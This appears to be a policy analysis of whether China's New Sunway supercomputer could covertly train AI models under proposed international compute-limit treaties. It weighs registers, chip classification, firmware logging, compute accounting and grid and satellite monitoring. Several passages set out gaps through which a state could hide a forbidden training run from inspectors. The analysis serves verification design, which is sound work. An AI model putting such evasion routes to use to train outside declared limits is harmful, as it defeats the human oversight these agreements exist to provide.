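| Hardware | Training test | Utilisation | Software | Finished language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Sunway | 1.93 trillion parameters, 96,000 processors | 22% (FP16) | 60,000 lines of hand-written operators | Possibly part of WuDao 2.0 |
| LineShine | 6.3 billion parameters (satellite images), 40,960 processors | 15.7% (BF16) | PyTorch with extensive changes | No clear sign of one |
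| CNIS | 11.5 billion parameters (atoms), 45,056 accelerators | 35.5% (FP32) | PyTorch with ROCm-compatible libraries | No clear sign of one |
| Sunway AI card | 70 billion parameters, 128 cards | Unclear | SDAA | Unclear |
| Huawei Ascend | 718 billion parameters, about 6,000 NPUs | 30.0% | Tuned by Huawei's own engineers | Pangu Ultra MoE |

A Chinese developer with a free choice would almost certainly train a new language model on accelerators. Ascend is the only hardware in the table with a detailed public account of training a large language model to a competitive standard. An accelerator cluster also needs far fewer chips, and its owner does not have to write a library of operators before starting. Building a larger New Sunway would not remove either disadvantage.

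Simulation is different because much of it still needs FP64, and the newest AI chips are slower at that than earlier ones. According to Dongarra's figures, Nvidia's peak for FP64 matrix arithmetic fell from 67 teraFLOP/s on the H200 to 33 on Rubin, while the FP16 peak rose fourfold. An LX2 has almost twice Rubin's FP64 speed. Programmers can partly compensate by combining several less precise multiplications into one precise one, but this works best for dense matrices, and many simulations use sparse ones.

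Scientists are already using LineShine for such work. *CerebroSim* (2026) simulates a whole brain with 100 trillion synapses, and *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) calculates the quantum behaviour of electrons in very large samples of material. LineShine scored 22.0 petaFLOP/s on the sparse benchmark HPCG, the highest score in the world, compared with 5.91 for the New Sunway. A second New Sunway would therefore be a poor choice for science too.

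The existing Sunway processor is still useful for programs that mix simulation with neural networks. The rocket-flame simulation by Guo and colleagues solves the fluid-flow equations and uses neural networks for the chemistry on the same nodes. With FP16 in the networks, it sustained 1.18 exaFLOP/s on 98,304 nodes, or 21.8 per cent of peak, practically the same as BaGuaLu's best result. It could simulate an engine with more than 100 fuel injectors. Running both parts on a general-purpose processor avoids moving data between one chip for the simulation and another for the neural networks.

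The New Sunway's owners could also use it for AI training when accelerators are scarce, since much of the software exists and they have already paid for the machine. Fine-tuning and medium-sized training runs would be the most realistic uses.

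## Could such a machine train a model in secret under an international agreement?

In less than two weeks, the New Sunway could exceed the strictest limits that researchers have proposed for AI training. Several of the checks they recommend would miss it because those checks track specialised AI chips that a few companies sell worldwide. China would find it hard to hide the machine, which is large, uses a lot of power and is already well known. Inspectors would have more trouble working out what it was computing.

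Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, distinguishes completeness from correctness. Completeness means that inspectors know about every chip that could train a model, and correctness means that the owners use those chips as declared. A state could train a model covertly if either one fails, by leaving a machine out of its declaration or by running a forbidden job on a machine it has declared.

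No such agreement exists yet, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training compute and registers and inspects the hardware.

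### How low is the limit?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four set numerical limits: the draft by Scher and colleagues, and proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The last column shows how long the New Sunway would take to reach each limit at 1 exaFLOP/s.

| Proposal | Rule | Training compute | Time needed |
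|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring starts | 10^22 FLOP | 2.8 hours |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | 28 hours |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban on training new models | 10^24 FLOP | 12 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban | 10^25 FLOP | 116 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Licence needed | 10^25 FLOP | 116 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Ban | 10^27 FLOP | 32 years |

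If the ban starts at 10^27 FLOP, the New Sunway alone cannot do enough computation to break it. Parshall estimates that the longest training run worth starting under such an agreement is about two years. In that time the machine would perform about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

At 10^24 FLOP the machine matters a great deal. Anyone can download the weights of many strong models. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using those models, and try instead to prevent large modifications to them. The New Sunway could reach their limit for such modifications in 28 hours, which may be the most worrying figure. Scher and colleagues also count FLOP as 16-bit equivalents or as the total in the format used, whichever is higher, so using FP32 would not lower the count.

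A high limit may not stay high, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), they cut it to about a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over four years. For a world with restrictions on AI research, Parshall uses a slower rate, with efficiency growing 50 per cent a year, and the same fall would take about 11 years.

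Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre also propose limits on a computer's speed. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s and ban anything above 10^19, while Aguirre would set those thresholds at 10^18 and 10^20. The New Sunway's FP16 peak is between 5 and 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so both proposals would allow it with a licence.

### Is the SW26010-Pro an AI chip?

Most verification proposals depend on a register of AI chips, so somebody has to decide which chips belong in it. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues faced this problem when they compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They started from an existing list of machine-learning hardware and used four features to judge chips not on it.

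| Feature | SW26010-Pro |
|---|---|
| Number formats common in AI training, such as FP16 or INT8 | Yes |
| Units built for multiplying matrices | Apparently not, since its vector units account for its whole peak speed |
| High-bandwidth memory or similar | No, ordinary DDR4 |
| Used to train a model in Epoch AI's list of notable models | Unclear |

The New Sunway clearly has only one of the four. In a footnote, Pilz and colleagues write that they were unsure whether to count its processors because they "primarily serve as CPUs". They included the machine because the chips support 16-bit operations and the system was among the ten fastest of its time. It is therefore the first AI supercomputer in their data with more than 100,000 AI chips.

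Under a treaty, the classification of the SW26010-Pro could decide whether inspectors may enter the building, whereas researchers compiling a dataset can settle the question in a footnote. China could argue in good faith that the chip is a general-purpose processor for science, and most of its published uses would support that.

Several leading proposals would not count the SW26010-Pro as an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart use the criteria of American export controls, which consider a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker markets it for data centres. The SW26010-Pro falls far below the main performance threshold. Scher and Thiergart's method excludes sites with few or no AI chips, so inspectors could rule out the New Sunway before visiting it.

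The earliest detailed design for verifying training through hardware, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), also covers only specialised chips. Shavit admits that, because models can be trained on other chips, his system cannot reliably detect runs below a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten leave CPUs to later research, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether data-centre CPUs are relevant to a halt.

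### Counting capacity instead of chip models

Scher and colleagues largely avoid the problem by counting computing capacity. Their rules apply to any connected group of chips that could be set up to train or run AI and has more than 16 H100-equivalents, measured by peak FP16 speed. Their examples include "every supercomputer".

An H100 peaks at 989 teraFLOP/s in this format, so the number of SW26010-Pros that reaches the limit is

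16 × 989 ÷ 55.3 ≈ 286

A single supernode of 256 processors would fall just below the limit, at 14.3 H100-equivalents. The 96,000 processors that BaGuaLu used come to about 5,400 H100-equivalents, or 335 times the limit. Epoch AI's method, which compares 8-bit speeds, gives half as many. Even TaihuLight would exceed the limit several times over on its 64-bit speed alone.

The draft's second limit is 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. Fourteen New Sunway nodes have more memory than that, but Parshall reads the rule as excluding CPU memory. The SW26010-Pro has one main memory that serves as both, so it is again unclear whether the limit applies. The register has a similar gap, because states must list the "AI chips" in each cluster, and the draft's definition of an AI chip may include hardware designed for other purposes that people can "effectively" repurpose. BaGuaLu is the best evidence that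 the SW26010-Pro meets this test, although people could dispute whether 22 per cent utilisation counts as "effectively" repurposing it.

A list of chip models is much easier to apply than a capacity rule, because customs officers can look up a part number and owners know in advance what they must declare. But someone has to add each new chip to the list, which is difficult when its designer publishes little and does not sell it abroad. A capacity rule covers an unknown chip as soon as inspectors can measure or estimate its speed.

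The limit should also be a fixed number rather than a share of the leading system's performance. Pilz and colleagues include a system only if it had at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance when it began operating. That suits a study of trends, but a copy of the New Sunway built today would reach only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the performance of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's figures. The dataset would exclude it, even though it could do 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

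The drawback of a capacity rule is that it covers weather centres, universities and weapons laboratories. The United States would have to declare El Capitan, which belongs to a nuclear weapons laboratory, and might have to let Chinese inspectors near it. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspecting sensitive government sites may be politically difficult. China would probably object to inspections of the New Sunway for the same reason, whether or not it planned to train anything there.

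### What a register and factory checks would find

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would submit its register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how the chips are connected.

For most AI chips, inspectors could compare the register with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Inspectors could not trace the SW26010-Pro this way, because a Chinese state laboratory developed it, a Chinese centre installed it, and no foreign company has a sales record. They would depend on China's declaration until they could check it another way.

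Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could also track new AI chips because production depends on very few suppliers: TSMC for advanced packaging, three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and ASML for extreme ultraviolet lithography. The SW26010-Pro has no high-bandwidth memory. If SMIC made it on a 14-nanometre process, the chip also needed neither TSMC's packaging nor extreme ultraviolet lithography. SMIC would still have used older ASML lithography machines, but it already owns those.

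Inspectors inside SMIC's factories could still count new processors. Shavit wrote in 2023 that fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. He proposed tracking every wafer from the factory to the finished chip's owner, with video cameras on key machines. Such tracking would work for a new batch of Sunway processors if the rules covered all advanced logic chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines advanced chips as 28 nanometres or better, which would include both generations of Sunway processor.

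Factory monitoring would miss chips that already exist. Nobody outside China knows how many SW26010-Pros were made, whether by SMIC or another foundry, or how many are stored as spares. Old production records could set an upper limit, if the foundry kept them and inspectors trusted them. The known machine needed only about 2,000 wafers, so the records would have to be fairly complete to rule out a second batch.

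### Can the chips report on themselves?

Shavit's system relies on firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. At random moments, the firmware saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash, a short code that identifies the copy. An inspector who later finds the hash can demand the matching copy and an account of the training run it came from. If the owner cannot explain the hash, the inspector has evidence of a violation.

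This needs surprisingly few inspections. Suppose each New Sunway processor saves a copy every ten days on average, and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of noticing a run that does 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. At full peak speed, which is the most cautious assumption, that run would occupy 7.3 per cent of the machine. About 95 per cent of the processors would save at least one copy in that time. Shavit's formula then gives

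ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.073 × 0.95) ≈ 32

Inspectors would need to check 33 of the 96,000 processors each month, or about 400 a year. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a copy of the model saved before the run reaches the limit is not proof of a violation.

Shavit notes that verification becomes harder if the chip's maker may have worked with its owner to disable the logging. A foreign inspector would have little reason to believe the New Sunway's logs, because the same state designs the processor, controls its firmware and runs the machine. There is also no public sign that the SW26010-Pro has suitable security features.

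Scher and Thiergart discuss adding a separate secure processor beside each chip, inside a case that reveals tampering. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and production and installation another year. This could work on Sunway nodes in principle, but engineers would have to design the processor for an unfamiliar board and install about 100,000 of them. The machine may be near the end of its useful life, so shutting it down might be cheaper.

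### What could inspectors establish on site?

A visit would settle most questions about the hardware. Inspectors would find about 105 cabinets, if outside estimates are right, and could open a random sample to check the processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". The main limitation of inspection is the labour it requires, which is a small problem for a machine in one place.

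Inspectors' access to the site is less certain. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the coalition's Executive Council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that a state may not have declared. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and its proactive decisions would need consensus. If that rule applies to challenge inspections, either country could block one on its own territory.

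After counting the processors, inspectors still have to find out what the machine does between visits. Shavit writes that there is no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing other scientific work such as climate modelling. He would therefore exempt some chips from logging. The exempt chips would be a minority on a typical AI cluster, but they might not be on the New Sunway, which runs mostly scientific work.

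One method that Scher and Thiergart describe is compute accounting. The owner records every job, and inspectors check enough of the records to confirm that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take the New Sunway 3.2 per cent of a year, so inspectors would have to account for about 97 per cent of the machine's time to rule it out. To rule out 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, they would have to account for 99.7 per cent. Repairs and failed jobs could easily take up more than the remainder. Power meters could confirm that idle cabinets were idle, but inspectors would still have to check the jobs that ran.

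Inspectors could check a job by repeating part of it. Shavit proposes doing this on a separate cluster that both sides trust, so that the owner's data stays private. But Sunway programs contain tens of thousands of lines written for one processor, so they will not run on Nvidia hardware. The trusted cluster would have to be made of Sunway nodes, perhaps a supernode disconnected from the rest of the machine, and the inspectors would again be relying on Chinese chips.

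Verifiers could also look for signs of training without seeing the program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, draws on 18 expert interviews and examines how to combine several layers of verification so that they cover one another's weaknesses. Its methods include measuring power and network traffic from outside the chip, which would bypass Sunway's firmware. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier that recognises training from routine hardware readings and is designed to resist evasion while protecting the owner's privacy.

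These methods would need new tests on the New Sunway, comparing training runs with the machine's usual simulations. Heavy use of 16-bit arithmetic would not be a reliable sign of training on its own. Most simulations need 64 bits, but the rocket-flame simulation by Guo and colleagues also used 16-bit neural networks, so this test would have wrongly flagged legitimate engineering research.

Limiting the network is even less suitable. Scher and Thiergart favour slow connections between groups of AI chips because these make large training runs inefficient but still let a finished model answer users. Large simulations also need fast connections, so the limit would stop most of the work the New Sunway was built for.

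### Satellites, power data and people

Satellites should be able to find a machine of this size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample from satellite images, and missed all four below that. The main clue is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. The only public figure for the New Sunway's power draw is about 35 MW. The true figure would have to be less than a third of that for the machine to fall below 10 MW.

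The New Sunway's old technology makes it easier to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, and they doubt that power use alone would reveal it. The New Sunway draws nearly six times as much power as that site but trains only about as fast as 2,500 to 3,000 H100s. Even so, a satellite image would reveal only a large computing site, not which processors were inside or what they were running.

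Parshall's work on electricity grids suggests that power data can reveal far smaller loads than satellite images can. The power entering a branch of the grid should equal the total on customers' meters plus small losses, so a gap points to an undeclared load. The British Columbia utility BC Hydro used this method against cannabis growers stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kW and that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak. The utility cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. The New Sunway draws roughly a thousand times as much power as one of those sites.

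BC Hydro wanted to find the growers, but under an international agreement the data would come from Chinese grid operators, over whom a government trying to conceal a machine would have influence. Foreign inspectors would need their own meters or some other way to check the readings. Changes in the power draw over time might also help identify what the machine is doing. Parshall cites research that separated training from inference in this way. Separating training from simulation may be harder, because simulations also repeat the same cycle of computing and communicating thousands of times.

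Interviews and whistleblower programmes could also provide evidence. They have a long history in arms control, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising mechanisms and includes a group aimed at covert projects. Sunway is a favourable case for gathering evidence from people because few engineers have trained large models on its processors, and many of them are named on papers. BaGuaLu alone had 25 authors. Inspectors would know whom to interview, though the engineers might not feel free to answer. AI coding tools have probably made expertise in training models on these processors less scarce since 2022.

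### Where is the machine, and is there a second one?

Public information about the New Sunway is poor for such a large machine, and even its location is uncertain. Outside specialists tentatively place it in Qingdao, while some news reports link it to the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, about 500 kilometres away, which ran TaihuLight. The addresses on scientific papers do not settle where it is, because a research team in Wuxi can use a computer in Qingdao over a network. Intelligence agencies very likely know the location, but an agreement would need evidence that every party could see.

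The number of machines is also somewhat unclear. In 2023, Tom's Hardware reported that the Wuxi centre had built a new supercomputer with 19.2 million cores in 49,230 nodes, and treated the New Sunway as that machine's predecessor. The report was based on a jet-engine airflow simulation that was a finalist for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award.

The Next Platform concluded from the paper on the same simulation that the work ran on the New Sunway. The paper describes a system with over 100,000 SW26010-Pro processors and a run on more than 350,000 core groups. With six core groups per processor, that comes to about 58,300 nodes, a little over half the machine. The prize organisers had warned that the sizes in their announcement were not final, which would explain why the two node counts differ.

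This explanation is much more likely than a second machine. The processor is the same, and Tom's Hardware probably mistook the part of the machine that the team used for the whole machine. A simulation of the Tonga volcanic eruption, a finalist for a related prize that year, used 39 million cores of the New Sunway, or about 100,000 nodes. The evidence still doesn't rule out another machine that nobody has written about.

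The difference would matter under a strict agreement. A separate system with 49,230 nodes would train at about 0.5 exaFLOP/s if it performed like the New Sunway, and could reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. Inspectors could settle this by visiting the known Sunway centres and counting cabinets, then asking for records of any missing processors.

### How much should inspectors worry?

The main reason to worry is that an exempt supercomputer would become much more attractive if an agreement put Huawei's accelerators under close monitoring. Chinese developers prefer those accelerators today because they are faster and easier to program. The New Sunway and much of the training software already exist, so its owners would not have to build or buy anything that might attract attention. The machine's normal work also gives it a legitimate reason to run at full power.

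There is less reason to worry because anyone looking for Sunway machines would start with a handful of known centres, and a new centre would need a large hall and tens of megawatts of power. Scientists also publish a lot about the New Sunway, which is how outsiders know its processor, network and approximate size. But these papers are weak evidence of its current use. They appear months after the work, whereas a forbidden run might last a day, and they cover only what their authors chose to publish.

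The New Sunway's modest throughput is a stronger reason to give it lower priority. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 30 times the New Sunway's computing power, so undercounting its chips by just over 3 per cent would overlook as much computing power as missing the New Sunway completely. Inspectors with limited time should probably check the accelerators first. But declaring a supercomputer takes very little effort, and any agreement with a limit near 10^24 FLOP should require it, whether or not the machine's processors count as AI chips.
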